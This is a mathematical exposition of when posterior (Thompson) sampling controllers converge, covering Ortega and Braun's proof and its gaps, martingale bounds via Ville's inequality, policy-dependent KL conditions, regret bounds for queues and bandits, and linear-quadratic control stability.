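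**Theorem 2.** Under boundedness, the posterior probability of every model outside the core tends to 0 with probability 1. By Theorem 1, the probability that the controller draws θ* stays above a positive constant. The evidence against a model outside the core grows without limit over the steps where the controller draws θ*, and the other steps can cancel only a bounded amount of it.

**Theorem 3.** Under boundedness and consistency, the controller's action probabilities converge to those of θ*'s policy with probability 1. Models outside the core no longer have any weight, and those inside it lead to nearly the same actions as θ*.

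The definition of the core has to hold for every ξ > 0, as in the earlier version of the proof. The journal version of *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* requires it to hold only for some ξ, but Theorem 1 may not guarantee that the controller draws θ* as often as that ξ requires.

Ortega and Braun illustrate the difference with two systems. One gives a reward after k consecutive uses of action A, the other after k consecutive uses of B, and the controller observes only the rewards. If both systems are equally likely at the start, a Bayes-optimal controller identifies the right one in k steps. A controller that draws a new system from the posterior at every step keeps a posterior of 0.5 until it happens to choose the same action k times in a row, which takes 2ᵏ − 1 steps on average, or about a million for k = 20.

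If k increases with time as 10√t, a long enough run almost certainly never occurs. Following the true model's policy at every step (ξ = 1) would still distinguish the rival from the true model, but following it half the time would not. The rival is therefore outside the core under the journal's definition and inside it under the earlier one. Ortega and Braun attribute the failure to boundedness, but under the earlier definition consistency already fails, because the rival is in the core and its policy gives the opposite action.

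### Boundedness fails when observations are noisy

In the boundedness condition, C may depend on δ but not on t. Suppose θ₁ is true and the doctor always gives A. Each success adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of evidence against θ₂, and each failure subtracts the same amount. The evidence from one patient averages 0.83 nats, with a standard deviation of 1.11. Because the patients are independent, the total after n patients typically differs from its mean by about 1.11 · √n.

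After 10,000 patients the standard deviation is 111 nats. The probability that the deviation is within C = 20 is then about 14 percent, and after a million patients it is about 1.4 percent. With a larger C the probability still falls toward zero, but later, so no constant satisfies the definition. The same happens in the 2009 simulation, although the rule converged there. The journal version changes the condition's name to "bounded variation" but keeps the inequality.

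If C grew in proportion to √t, the condition would hold in such cases, but the lower bound exp(−MC)/M in Theorem 1 would shrink to zero.

Boundedness can hold if the true system responds without noise. If A always succeeds and the rival model gives it a success rate of one half, each patient adds exactly ln 2 to the evidence against the rival, so the evidence never deviates from its mean. With noise, the fluctuations usually grow as evidence accumulates. If both models allow the same outcomes, the likelihood ratio of the rival to the truth has a mean of exactly 1 at each step. If every outcome favoured the truth, that mean would be below 1, so some outcomes must favour the rival.

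The theorems as written therefore do not cover even simple bandits, the problem on which Ortega and Braun tested the rule. They ran it 1,000 times on ten-armed bandits, for 1,000 steps each time. In the long run it performed about as well as Gittins indices, an exact method for discounted bandits, though Gittins indices did much better at the start. The rule works in cases the proof does not cover, which suggests looking for a different proof.

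### A lower bound without boundedness

Theorem 1 needs no assumption about how the evidence fluctuates. With the likelihood ratio Lₜ(θ) and the evidence ratio Jₜ = Σ w(θ) · Lₜ(θ) from Schwartz's proof, the posterior probability of θ* is w(θ*)/Jₜ. Once the controller has chosen its next action, the expected factor by which the next observation multiplies Lₜ(θ) is

Σ P(o | θ*) · P(o | θ) / P(o | θ*) = Σ P(o | θ) ≤ 1,

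where the sums run over the outcomes that are possible under θ*. This holds for every action, so no way of choosing actions can make Jₜ increase on average.

Ville's inequality applies to non-negative supermartingales, which are non-negative processes that never increase on average. If such a process starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches α is at most 1/α. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) calls the inequality a generalisation of Markov's inequality, which covers only a single time. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville interpreted it to mean that a gambler who starts with one unit of capital and bets at fair odds has little chance of ever winning the casino's entire capital α.

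If θ* has a prior probability of 0.25, then with probability at least 95 percent Jₜ never reaches 20. On that event, the posterior probability of θ* stays above

0.25/20 = 0.0125

forever. The general bound is δ · w(θ*), with probability at least 1 − δ. It holds at all times at once and does not depend on the number of models. With ten equally likely models, it gives 0.005 at the 95 percent level, whereas Ortega and Braun's argument would give about 2 · 10⁻¹⁰ even if boundedness held with C = 2.

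In the doctor's problem, the bound is somewhat cautious. Suppose θ₁ is true and has a prior probability of 0.25, and θ₂ is the only rival. The posterior probability of θ₁ falls below 0.0125 only if A's failures at some point outnumber its successes by three. The probability that this ever happens is (0.2/0.8)³ = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove the key step by showing that the ratio of prior to posterior at the true parameter is a martingale. They use this ratio to estimate the contents of a finite population, but note that it applies wherever one can compute a posterior. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) covers inputs that depend on past data, as a controller's actions do. It traces the bound to Ville in 1939, Wald in 1945 and Robbins in 1970, so it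 was available long before the 2010 proof.

The posterior probability of a model has a constant mean when averaged over the known prior, but if the true model is fixed, the reciprocal of its posterior probability has a constant mean instead. For example, suppose θ₁ is true and has a prior probability of 0.5. After one use of A, the ratio of prior to posterior is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if A succeeds and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it fails, so the mean ratio is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.

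Theorem 2 can be repaired in a similar way. Let αₜ be the affinity, or overlap, between the predictions of θ* and θ for step t, given the history and the chosen action. Dividing √Lₜ(θ) by the product of the affinities up to step t gives a non-negative martingale, which converges to a finite limit. If the sum of 1 − αₜ over all steps is infinite, the product of the affinities tends to zero, and so does the posterior probability of θ.

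The controller's probability of drawing θ* stays above some positive level, so this happens whenever the differences under θ*'s own actions have an infinite sum along the controller's history. With further assumptions on the KL divergence, one can also bound the speed of convergence. *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (Gimelfarb and Kim, 2023) gives such a bound even when some actions provide no information.

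### Why the surviving models do no harm

For each model, Lₜ(θ) converges with probability 1, so with finitely many models every posterior probability has a limit. Suppose this limit is positive for a false model θ. The controller then keeps drawing both θ* and θ, and tests the policies of both. It also eventually draws the same model many times in a row, so it tests plans that take several steps. If the two models kept making different predictions under either policy, the posterior probability of θ would converge to zero. In the limit, therefore, they predict the same data under θ*'s optimal policy π* and under θ's optimal policy π_θ.

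That is enough for good control. Let V(θ, π) be the expected return of policy π in model θ from the current situation. Then

V(θ*, π*) ≥ V(θ*, π_θ) = V(θ, π_θ) ≥ V(θ, π*) = V(θ*, π*).

The inequalities hold because π* is optimal for θ* and π_θ is optimal for θ. The equalities hold because the two models predict the same data under each of these policies. Since the chain begins and ends with the same value, all its terms are equal, and both policies are optimal in both models. The controller can therefore switch between the two policies at any step without loss.

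The same argument gives an approximate version. If the predictions differ by at most ε in total variation under every policy, and returns lie between 0 and 1, then the expected return of π_θ in the true system is at most 2ε below the optimum. For finitely many models and a fixed discount factor, this leads to asymptotic optimality without Ortega and Braun's two conditions. A later theorem extends the result to countably many models.

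Both equalities assume that the data determine the reward. Russo and colleagues include this assumption in their general formulation by making the reward a known function of the observed outcome. The argument fails without it. Suppose the doctor sees only whether a fever goes down, but the aim is survival after five years. Two models may make the same predictions about the fever but different predictions about which treatment keeps patients alive. Fever data never change the models' relative probabilities, so a doctor who samples from the posterior gives some patients the worse treatment forever.

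The argument also needs the two hypotheses to make the same predictions under both of their policies. If θ₂ is true and B is its best treatment, θ₁ predicts the same results for B as θ₂ does, but θ₁'s policy is to give A, which is worse. Posterior sampling eliminates θ₁ because the doctor gives A whenever θ₁ is drawn, and the results of A are, on average, evidence against θ₁.

Ortega and Braun's consistency condition applies to every model in the core of θ*, even one that would fail under its own policy. The condition does not hold in the doctor's problem, because θ₁ is in the core of θ₂ and recommends a different treatment, but the actions still converge. It would be enough to require consistency only of models that are in each other's cores, which is the case Ortega and Braun use to motivate the condition.

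### When the actions themselves converge

Optimal value does not determine which action the controller takes. Suppose treatments A and B each succeed 80 percent of the time in two models, which differ only in the success rate of a third treatment, C: 10 percent in the first model and 40 percent in the second. If the tailored policy gives A in the first model and B in the second, the doctor never gives C, so the posterior never changes. With equal prior probabilities, each patient gets A or B with probability one half. Every patient receives an optimal treatment, but the action probabilities do not converge to those of the true model's policy.

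Consistency rules this out by requiring the two models to share a policy. Ortega and Braun compare consistency to the sure-thing principle of expected utility theory, under which the choice between two options should not depend on parts of the problem where both have the same consequences. The principle supports ignoring C but does not determine how to choose between A and B.

It is enough here to break ties in a fixed order, so that every tailored policy takes the first optimal action on a common list. When two models agree under both policies, the action each policy takes is optimal in both models. Neither action can then come before the other on the list, so they are the same. The probability of taking θ*'s action therefore tends to 1 in the doctor's problem and in any other bandit with finitely many models.

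## How actions change the Kullback-Leibler condition

The convergence argument for finitely many models does not give a rate of convergence. Posterior sampling learns at a rate that depends on how much information its actions produce, but it does not choose actions to gain information.

Gimelfarb and Kim illustrate the problem with a queue that holds up to 40 customers. In each period, a customer arrives with unknown probability θ. If the server is open, the customer pays a toll and joins the queue. If it is closed, the controller does not find out whether anyone came. At the end of the period, the customer at the front leaves with probability 0.3. The controller incurs a small penalty for every customer in the queue.

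Suppose the true arrival rate is 0.3 and a rival model puts it at 0.6. An open period yields an average of

0.3 · ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.184 nats

of evidence against the rival, so 25 open periods cut its odds about a hundredfold. A closed period yields none.

### Divergence under a policy

Let ν_π(s) be the long-run share of time that the true system spends in state s under policy π. The policy-dependent KL divergence is

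D_π(θ*‖θ) = Σ ν_π(s) · KL(P(· | s, π(s), θ*) ‖ P(· | s, π(s), θ)),

where the sum runs over states. It is the average evidence against θ per step while the controller follows π. Gopalan and Mannor call it the marginal KL divergence. For the queue, three policies give very different values:

| Policy | Periods that show arrivals | Divergence per period | Periods until the rival's odds fall a hundredfold |
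|---|---|---|---|
| Open unless the queue is full | 98% | 0.181 | 26 |
| Open only when the queue is empty | 59% | 0.108 | 43 |
| Always closed | 0% | 0 | Never |

In the inventory problem of Milz and colleagues, the seasons determined the weights in the average, so each model had a fixed distance from the truth. In the queue, a model's distance depends on the controller's actions, which depend on the current posterior over the models.

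With finitely many models, Schwartz's KL condition only requires the prior to give the true model positive probability, so a prior that gives both arrival rates positive probability satisfies it under all three policies. Under the closed policy, Schwartz's other condition fails because no test can distinguish an arrival rate of 0.3 from one of 0.6 without data on arrivals. The theorems on posterior sampling must therefore assume that the controller's behaviour produces data that could make such a test possible.

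### When every action is informative

*Thompson Sampling for Stochastic Control: The Finite Parameter Case* (Michael Jong Kim, 2017) makes the strongest such assumption. It assumes that there are finitely many models, states and actions, and that every action in every state separates every pair of models by a divergence of at least some ε > 0. The controller therefore learns at a minimum rate whichever actions it takes. Kim proves that the expected posterior probability of the false models is at most a · exp(−bt) after t steps, for some positive constants a and b.

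Adelman and colleagues go through the proof. Let Zₜ(θ) be the total log-likelihood ratio in favour of θ* over θ after t steps.

1. Split Zₜ(θ) into the sum of the expected evidence at each step, which is at least εt, and the sum of the deviations from it, which is a martingale.
2. Suppose no single deviation exceeds d. Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for martingales, then gives a probability of at most exp(−ε²t/(8d²)) that the deviations cancel half of εt.
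3. Otherwise Zₜ(θ) is at least εt/2, and the odds of θ against θ* have fallen by a factor of at least exp(εt/2).

The constants from this proof give a conservative bound. When the two arrival rates have equal prior probabilities and the server can always observe arrivals, ε is 0.184 and d is 0.877. The bound on the posterior error is then still above one half after 100 periods and takes about 1,000 periods to reach 0.004.

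The affinity, or overlap, between the two models' predictions gives a shorter proof and a better rate. If O is the odds of the false model, its posterior probability is O/(1 + O), which is at most √O/2. Each step multiplies the expected value of √O by the affinity, which is

√(0.3 · 0.6) + √(0.7 · 0.4) ≈ 0.953.

The expected error after t periods is therefore at most 0.953ᵗ/2, which falls to 0.004 after 100 periods. This argument works without a bound d on the evidence from a single step. With more than two models, the bound is a sum of similar terms, one for each false model.

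Later papers report Kim's regret bound in two ways. Gimelfarb and Kim cite an average regret per step of order 1/T, which keeps the total bounded. *Improved Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Linear Quadratic Control Problems* gives a total of order log T. The exponential rate implies the stronger bound, the bounded total. If the expected probability of a wrong draw at step t is at most a · exp(−bt), the expected number of wrong draws over all time is at most a/(1 − exp(−b)). In a finite system where the optimal policy has a single long-run distribution, each wrong action adds only a bounded amount of regret, including its effect on later states, so the total regret stays bounded.

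For the two arrival rates, the affinity bound limits the controller to about 11 wrong draws on average, however long it runs. This does not contradict Lai and Robbins's logarithmic lower bound, which applies to bandits where the controller can only learn about an arm by pulling it.

### General state spaces and the existence of a limit

Adelman and colleagues extend Kim's result to discounted problems with general state and action spaces. They keep the finite set of models and the requirement that every action separate every pair of models. They also require the densities of rewards and next states to stay above a positive constant. The system can then move from any state to any region of the state space in one step, so no choice is irreversible.

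Under these conditions, they bound the expected residual regret (the expected loss still to come) at period n by

2M(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · a · exp(−bn),

where M is the largest expected reward per step. For γ = 0.9 the factor in front of a is 380M. Rewards in their model are never negative, so a single wrong action can cost at most M/(1 − γ), and a factor of 100M would be enough.

In the paper's simulation, the controller identified the true model after about 40 periods on average over 100 runs. The rewards are normal with variance 0.1, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models is 0.8 nats under the better action and 0.2 under the worse one. (The paper's appendix gives 0.16 and 0.04 because it drops a factor of 5.) Normal densities have no positive lower bound, so the example does not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but the affinity argument covers it. The affinity is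 0.951 for the worse action. Even if the controller always took that action, the expected posterior error after 40 periods would be at most 0.07, and with the better action it would be below 0.0002.

To show that the posterior converges on individual runs as well as on average, Adelman and colleagues assume that it has a limit, which rules out endless oscillation. This assumption is unnecessary, because with finitely many models the martingale argument already proves that the limit exists.

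The exponential bound also gives the result directly. The expected posterior errors have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the errors have a finite sum and tend to zero. By the same reasoning, residual regret tends to zero on almost every run, so we need not assume that its limit exists either. This argument does not apply to the excursion example of Leike and colleagues because that example has infinitely many rival models, and no observation separates the later ones from the truth until the time when they begin to differ from it.

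Adelman and colleagues acknowledge that exploration is passive under their condition, because the controller learns everything about its environment regardless of its actions. The admission-control queue violates this condition.

### One informative state is enough

Gimelfarb and Kim call an action informative in a state if it separates every pair of models there. They allow uninformative actions and replace Kim's condition with three weaker ones:

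- In the true system, the optimal policy leads to a single long-run distribution over states.
- In one particular state, the optimal action under every model is informative.
- There is a fixed reference policy that keeps returning to this state, and any controller that takes only actions that are optimal for some model visits the state at least as often.

In the queue, the special state is the empty one. The toll is 10 and the penalty is 0.15 per customer per period. An empty server should be open at any arrival rate because a new customer's toll exceeds the expected waiting penalty. Posterior sampling therefore opens an empty server whichever model it draws.

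The reference policy admits everyone until the queue is full. If arrivals and service are otherwise the same, a controller that sometimes closes the server to new arrivals never has a longer queue than the reference policy, so its queue is empty at least as often.

The number of visits to the empty state grows in proportion to time, except with exponentially small probability. Each visit adds at least a fixed amount of expected evidence against every false model, so the rest of Kim's proof still applies. The posterior error again falls exponentially, and the average regret is of order 1/T.

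But the guaranteed rate can be extremely low, because the proof counts only visits to the special state. At a true arrival rate of 0.3, the reference policy has an empty queue in about 2.5 percent of periods. If only those periods counted, the odds of the 0.6 model would take about 1,000 periods to fall a hundredfold. At a true arrival rate of 0.9, the reference queue is empty about once in 10⁵² periods. The theorem still holds, but its constants are uninformative over any realistic length of time. A real controller learns from every open period, including those with customers waiting.

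The simulations fit this more favourable picture. Gimelfarb and Kim gave the controller nine possible arrival rates, from 0.1 to 0.9, and averaged over five million runs. The reciprocal of the average regret grew roughly linearly with time, as it would if average regret fell as 1/T.

The same pattern appears in two other problems. In one, a shop does not observe unmet demand. When its shelves are empty, restocking is optimal under every model, and sales then provide information about demand. In the other, a firm can set a price so high that nobody joins its queue. When the queue is empty, the optimal price under every model is low enough to attract customers.

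The empty queue would not be informative if the service rate were unknown, because there is nobody to serve. Gimelfarb and Kim point out that the special state and the informative state can be different. It is enough for the controller to have a positive probability of reaching the informative state between successive visits to the special state.

### When the best action teaches nothing

The doctor's problem does not meet these conditions. It has only one state, and treatment B, which is best under θ₂, is uninformative. If θ₂ is true, the doctor learns only by drawing the false model θ₁ and giving A, which happens less often as the posterior probability of θ₂ rises.

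Each use of A yields 0.83 nats against θ₁ on average. When the probability of θ₁ has fallen to 1/1,000, the doctor waits about 1,000 patients for the next use of A. The posterior error therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially. The number of patients who have received A after T patients is about

ln T / 0.83 ≈ 1.2 · ln T,

plus a constant. That is about 8 of the first 1,000 patients and 17 of the first million. If θ₁ is true instead, the best treatment A is informative, and the expected number of wrong treatments stays bounded forever. With the same prior and the same controller, regret can thus be bounded under one model and logarithmic under the other.

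Gopalan and Mannor prove a general bound of this kind for a controller that redraws whenever the system returns to a reference state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of suboptimal actions in the first T steps is at most

c₀ + C · ln T

for all large enough T. The constant c₀ depends on δ, the system and the prior.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose the controller has followed each policy π for V_π steps. If the observed frequencies are close to their expected values, the posterior weight of θ is approximately proportional to

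w(θ) · exp(−Σ V_π · D_π(θ*‖θ)),

where the sum runs over policies. The controller follows the truly optimal policy π* a positive fraction of the time, so models that π* separates from the truth disappear exponentially fast. The troublesome models agree with θ* under π* but recommend a different policy, as θ₁ does when θ₂ is true. The controller stops drawing such a model once its posterior probability has fallen to about 1/T, since it then expects at most about one more draw in T steps. Reaching that level takes about ln T nats of evidence, which can come only from suboptimal policies.

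### The constant as an optimisation problem

One experiment can provide evidence against several models at once, so C is usually smaller than the total obtained by ruling out each model separately. Gopalan and Mannor define C through a worst-case game. The player increases the number of times the controller has used each suboptimal policy, trying to make the total count as large as possible before all of these policies have dropped out. A policy drops out, and its count stops growing, when the evidence against every troublesome model that recommends it reaches ln T. C is the largest total count divided by ln T.

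Consider a bandit whose best arm provides no evidence against two false models. Model θₐ recommends arm a and model θ_b recommends arm b. The divergences from the truth are:

| False model | Arm a | Arm b |
|---|---|---|
| θₐ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| θ_b | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If each arm gave evidence only against its own model, each would need 2 · ln T pulls, so C would be 4. Here, the worst order starts with 2 · ln T pulls of arm a, which rule out θₐ and provide half the evidence needed against θ_b. Another ln T pulls of arm b provide the rest, so C = 3. A controller that alternated between the arms would need only about 2.67 · ln T pulls in total.

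Shared evidence matters much more in problems with many states. A queue with 51 possible lengths and two service speeds has 2⁵¹ deterministic policies (more than two quadrillion), and a bandit algorithm that treated each policy as a separate arm would have a constant of that order. Gopalan and Mannor show that the constant C shrinks when many suboptimal policies separate each troublesome model from the truth. If there are N policies, at least L suboptimal ones separate each such model by at least Δ, and the model's own recommended policy also separates it by at least Δ, then C is at most proportional to (N − L)/Δ.

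A logarithmic term is unavoidable in many of these problems. Gopalan and Mannor cite a lower bound that Agrawal and colleagues proved for controlled Markov chains in 1989, which involves the same policy-dependent divergences.

Gopalan and Mannor also bound the shortfall in collected reward by a quantity that grows roughly as √T. The shortfall is the difference between T times the best average reward and the actual reward on a single run. Even a controller that knew θ* would typically deviate from that benchmark by an amount of order √T, because the system is random, so the bound is compatible with a logarithmic number of mistakes.

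### What a continuous prior needs

With a continuum of models, no fixed ε can separate θ* from all the others, because some lie arbitrarily close to it. After 1,000 observed periods at an arrival rate of 0.3, the posterior typically has a standard deviation of about 0.014, and the controller will practically never draw exactly 0.3. But there are only finitely many deterministic policies, and nearby rates usually have the same optimal one, so a small error in the drawn rate need not affect the controller's actions.

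Banjević and Kim (2019), in *Thompson Sampling for Stochastic Control: The Continuous Parameter Case*, study this setting with general state and action spaces and an average-cost criterion. Gopalan and Mannor keep states and actions finite and make five assumptions:

1. Recurrence: in the true system, every policy that is optimal for some model in the prior returns to the reference state with probability 1.
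2. Bounded likelihood ratios: for every model in the prior and every transition, the log-likelihood ratio to the truth lies between −Γ and Γ for some constant Γ.
3. A unique optimal policy: only π* achieves the best average reward in the true system. This mainly simplifies the presentation.
4. A posterior floor: as long as the observed transition frequencies stay close to their expected values, the posterior probability of drawing a model that recommends π* stays above a positive constant.
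5. Prior mass: the prior gives enough probability to neighbourhoods of θ* that depend on which policies the controller has used.

The fifth assumption takes the place of Schwartz's KL condition. A cycle is the time between two visits to the reference state. Let k_π be the number of cycles with policy π, let τ_π be their expected length, and let k be the total number of cycles. The neighbourhood contains every model θ with

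Σ k_π · τ_π · D_π(θ*‖θ) ≤ 1.

The left-hand side is the expected total evidence against θ after those cycles, so the neighbourhood contains the models for which this is at most one nat. The neighbourhood shrinks as k grows, but only in the directions that the chosen policies explore. The assumption requires the neighbourhood's prior probability to be at least a constant times k^(−a₂), however the controller has divided its time among policies. When all but 3 · (ln k)² of the cycles use π*, a different number a₄ may replace a₂ in the exponent.

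To see where the power of k comes from, suppose a success rate is unknown, with a uniform prior and a true value of 0.5. A model with rate 0.5 + δ has a divergence of about 2δ² per trial, so after k trials the neighbourhood contains the models with |δ| < 1/√(2k). Its prior probability is about 0.14 for k = 100 and 0.014 for k = 10,000. Each parameter that the data inform therefore contributes 1/2 to the exponent.

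Gopalan and Mannor work out an example with two states and two actions. The reward depends only on the state, and each of the four combinations of state and action has its own unknown probability of moving to the other state. A controller that tries both actions in both states learns about all four parameters, so a₂ = 4 × 1/2 = 2. The optimal policy uses only one action in each state and tests only two parameters, so a₄ = 1, ignoring logarithmic factors.

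Only a₄ affects the constant C, which is proportional to 1 + a₄. After T steps, the evidence ratio, the denominator in Bayes' rule, may have fallen to about T^(−a₄). The controller then needs (1 + a₄) · ln T nats of evidence against a false model to bring that model's posterior probability down to 1/T. In the two-state example, it therefore needs twice as much evidence as it would if the prior gave θ* itself positive probability.

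This requirement is stricter than KL support. Suppose the prior density near the true success rate is proportional to exp(−1/|δ|). Every KL neighbourhood still has positive prior probability, but after 10,000 trials the relevant neighbourhood has a prior probability of order exp(−141) or less, and this probability falls faster than any power of k. The posterior may still converge, but the theorem gives no logarithmic bound.

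The fourth assumption is harder to interpret because it concerns the posterior, which the proof is meant to control. With finitely many models, it follows from the other assumptions if θ* has positive prior probability. With a continuous prior, θ* has probability zero, so the lower bound from Ville's inequality does not apply. Gopalan and Mannor verify the assumption in the two-state example, where the prior is uniform over transition probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1. One would have to check it separately for other continuous problems.

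### The queue experiment

To test the method, Gopalan and Mannor simulated a queue with room for 50 packets. Slow service sends a packet with probability 0.3 and has no penalty, while fast service sends one with probability 0.8 and has a penalty of 25 units per step. Each packet sent gives a reward of 200 units, and each waiting packet adds a penalty of 1 unit per step. The arrival rate is a bell-shaped function of queue length with an unknown centre and width.

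Over 1,000 runs of up to a million steps, posterior sampling had much lower regret at long horizons than UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm from the RiverSwim test. Posterior sampling started from a uniform prior over 190 combinations of centre and width, so every transition helped it estimate the same two numbers. UCRL2 estimated the transition probabilities separately for each queue length and service speed.

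This is good evidence that shared structure helps, but weaker evidence for posterior sampling itself, because only one of the two algorithms was given the shape of the arrival curve. An optimistic algorithm with the same 190 models would have been a fairer comparison.

The reported setup also contains a discrepancy. Relative to the number of states, the true width is 0.3, but the prior's grid contains only the widths 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 2.0. If these values are correct, the prior did not contain the true model, and the theorem does not cover the experiment. The good performance would then show some tolerance for a slightly wrong prior.

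### Learning the whole model

Gopalan and Mannor's controller may never learn the parts of the system that its optimal policy does not use. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions in Markov Decision Process* (Li and Laber, 2019) gives a result that covers the whole model. It applies to any policy that explores enough, and allows general state and action spaces and models with infinitely many parameters.

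The distance between two models is the squared Hellinger distance between their predictions, averaged over states and actions with fixed weights μ(s, a). The main condition is a lower bound on how often the controller visits each state-action pair. After any history up to step i, and under every model, the average probability of visiting (s, a) during the next few steps must be at least αᵢ · μ(s, a). The numbers αᵢ may fall over time.

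The sum of the αᵢ serves roughly as the sample size. The error of a test between θ* and a distant model decreases exponentially in this sum times the squared distance. Suppose a controller takes every action with probability at least 1/√t at step t, and the system keeps returning to every state. After 10,000 steps the sum is about 200, so the guarantee is roughly as strong as one from 200 well-spread observations. With a minimum probability of 1/t, the sum would be only about 10.

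Two other conditions resemble those of Barron and colleagues for independent data. One limits the complexity of the set of models, so that a single test can reject many of them. The other compares the prior mass near θ* with the mass farther away. A model is near θ* if the KL divergence between their distributions of the entire history under the controller's policy is small and the fluctuations of the log-likelihood ratio are bounded.

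Ordinary posterior sampling can fail the condition on visits. The doctor gives A with probability equal to the posterior probability of θ₁, and each failure of A divides the odds of θ₁ by four. If the odds start even and A fails ten times in a row, the probability that the doctor gives A next is below one in a million. Since the lower bound must hold for every possible history, the αᵢ have a finite sum, and the theorem does not guarantee convergence. Li and Laber therefore propose a variant of Thompson sampling for which they prove a posterior rate and a bound on the number of suboptimal actions.

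Forced exploration causes extra mistakes. A controller that acts randomly with probability 1/√t takes about 2,000 random actions in a million steps, whereas the sampling doctor gives the wrong treatment about 17 times.

### Which conditions concern the prior

A designer can choose how much probability to give each model but cannot choose how the system responds. The assumptions divide as follows:

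| Source | Prior probabilities | System, set of models and controller |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | Positive for θ* | Every action separates every pair of finitely many models |
| Adelman and colleagues | Positive for θ* | As for Kim, with densities above a positive constant |
| Gimelfarb and Kim | Positive for θ* | Optimal actions separate all pairs of finitely many models in one regularly visited state |
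| Gopalan and Mannor | Mass near θ* falls no faster than a power of the number of cycles | Recurrence, bounded likelihood ratios, unique optimal policy |
| Li and Laber | Enough mass near θ* compared with the mass farther away | Frequent visits to every relevant state and action, limited complexity of the models |

Gopalan and Mannor's posterior floor belongs in both columns, because it depends on the prior and on the data that the system produces.

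With finitely many models, almost all the difficulty is in the last column. Raising the prior probability of θ* from 0.01 to 0.5 increases its log odds by about 4.6 nats, equivalent to the evidence from 25 open periods in the queue, but closed periods remain uninformative.

A larger set of models is more likely to include the truth, but the controller must distinguish more models. For example, suppose the designer of the admission controller adds a model in which customers arrive at a rate of 0.3 when the queue is empty and 0.6 when it is not. If the true rate is always 0.3, the empty state no longer distinguishes the true model from all the others, and Gimelfarb and Kim's theorem does not apply. The controller can still rule out the new model by opening the server while customers are waiting. If neither model's optimal policy ever does that, the controller performs just as well without distinguishing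 the two.

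## Linear systems: stability and informative inputs

Gopalan and Mannor's theorem requires finitely many states and bounded log-likelihood ratios. An aircraft in flight meets neither condition, because its speed and angles vary continuously and a single large deviation can provide almost any amount of evidence. The standard model for such problems is a linear system with quadratic costs. A suitable prior is easy to choose, but the controller's feedback can make two models indistinguishable, and one bad draw from the posterior can make the system unstable.

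### The linear-quadratic problem

The state x and the control u are now vectors, and the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + wₜ,

where w is normally distributed noise. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, with known positive definite matrices Q and R, so large deviations from zero and large controls are both expensive. The aim is to minimise the average cost. If A and B are known, the optimal control is a linear function of the state, u = −Kx, and K is called the gain.

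With a single state, a single control, a cost of qx² + ru² and a noise variance of 1, the optimal gain is

k = abP / (r + b²P), where P = q + a²rP / (r + b²P).

The second equation is the Riccati equation, and its positive solution P is also the lowest possible average cost. *Learning-based Control of Unknown Linear Systems with Thompson Sampling* (Ouyang, Gagrani and Jain, 2017) includes a simulation of a system with a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and a cost of 2x² + u². The lowest average cost for this system is 3.52, and the optimal gain is 0.842. With this gain, the next state is (0.9 − 0.5 · 0.842)x = 0.479x plus noise. The system is stable if the closed-loop coefficient a − bk, here 0.479, lies between −1 and 1.

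If two models differ by Δa and Δb, the KL divergence between their one-step predictions is ½(Δa·x + Δb·u)². Under a stabilising gain, every KL neighbourhood therefore contains a small disc around the true pair (a, b). A normal prior gives every such disc positive probability, so the KL support condition holds for any true values.

### What a fixed gain hides

As in the least-squares example, data gathered under a fixed gain k depend only on a − bk. Suppose the true model is (0.9, 0.5) and a rival is (1.3, 1.0). The policy-dependent KL divergence between them is

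(0.4 − 0.5k)² / (2(1 − c²)),

where c is the true closed-loop coefficient.

| Gain k | a − bk, true model | a − bk, rival | Divergence per step (nats) | Steps until the rival's odds fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.039 | 117 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Never |
| 0.842 (optimal for the true model) | 0.479 | 0.458 | 0.0003 | 16,000 |
| 0.997 (optimal for the rival) | 0.401 | 0.303 | 0.0058 | 790 |

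For certainty-equivalent controllers, a common remedy is to add random perturbations to the control, which costs something for as long as they last.

Posterior sampling varies the gain without added perturbations. In the table, drawing the rival produces about 20 times as much evidence against it as drawing the true model. More generally, the models that a gain k cannot tell apart form a line, a − bk = c. If c and k are not zero, only one model on this line has k as its own optimal gain, namely the one with

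a = (rk² + qc²) / (c(q + rk²)).

For k = 0.8 and c = 0.5, that model is (0.864, 0.455). If the posterior had narrowed to the line but not yet to a point, different draws would lead to different gains, and the resulting data would separate the models on the line.

A rough calculation shows that this process is slow. Let v be the posterior variance along the line. The variance of the drawn gains is proportional to v, and each step adds information proportional to v. The precision 1/v therefore grows at a rate proportional to v, so v falls as 1/√t, and quadrupling the running time only halves it. The regret per step is proportional to the squared error in the gain, so it also falls as 1/√t, and the total regret grows as √T. With finitely many models, regret could stay bounded or grow logarithmically, but here some wrong models are always too close to the truth for the data to have ruled them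 out.

### Draws that destabilise the system

Suppose the true model is still (0.9, 0.5), but the controller draws (1.5, 0.2). The drawn model is unstable and responds weakly to control, so its optimal gain is large, at 4.36. In the true system, this gain gives a closed-loop coefficient of −1.28. The state therefore changes sign at every step and grows about 140-fold in 20 steps, although the system would have been stable with no control.

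Such a mistake quickly produces evidence against the drawn model. One step yields an average of 1.8 nats of evidence at x = 1 and 182 nats at x = 10. A controller that redraws soon will probably drop the model, but one that keeps it incurs a cost that grows with the square of the state.

With an unrestricted normal prior, the expected cost is infinite. When |a| is above 1 and b is close to 0, the optimal gain k is approximately (a² − 1)/(ab). The prior has positive density at b = 0, so the probability that |k| exceeds a large K falls only as 1/K, and the mean of k² is infinite. Every run has a finite cost, but Bayesian regret cannot be bounded unless the prior or the sampler excludes models that are almost uncontrollable.

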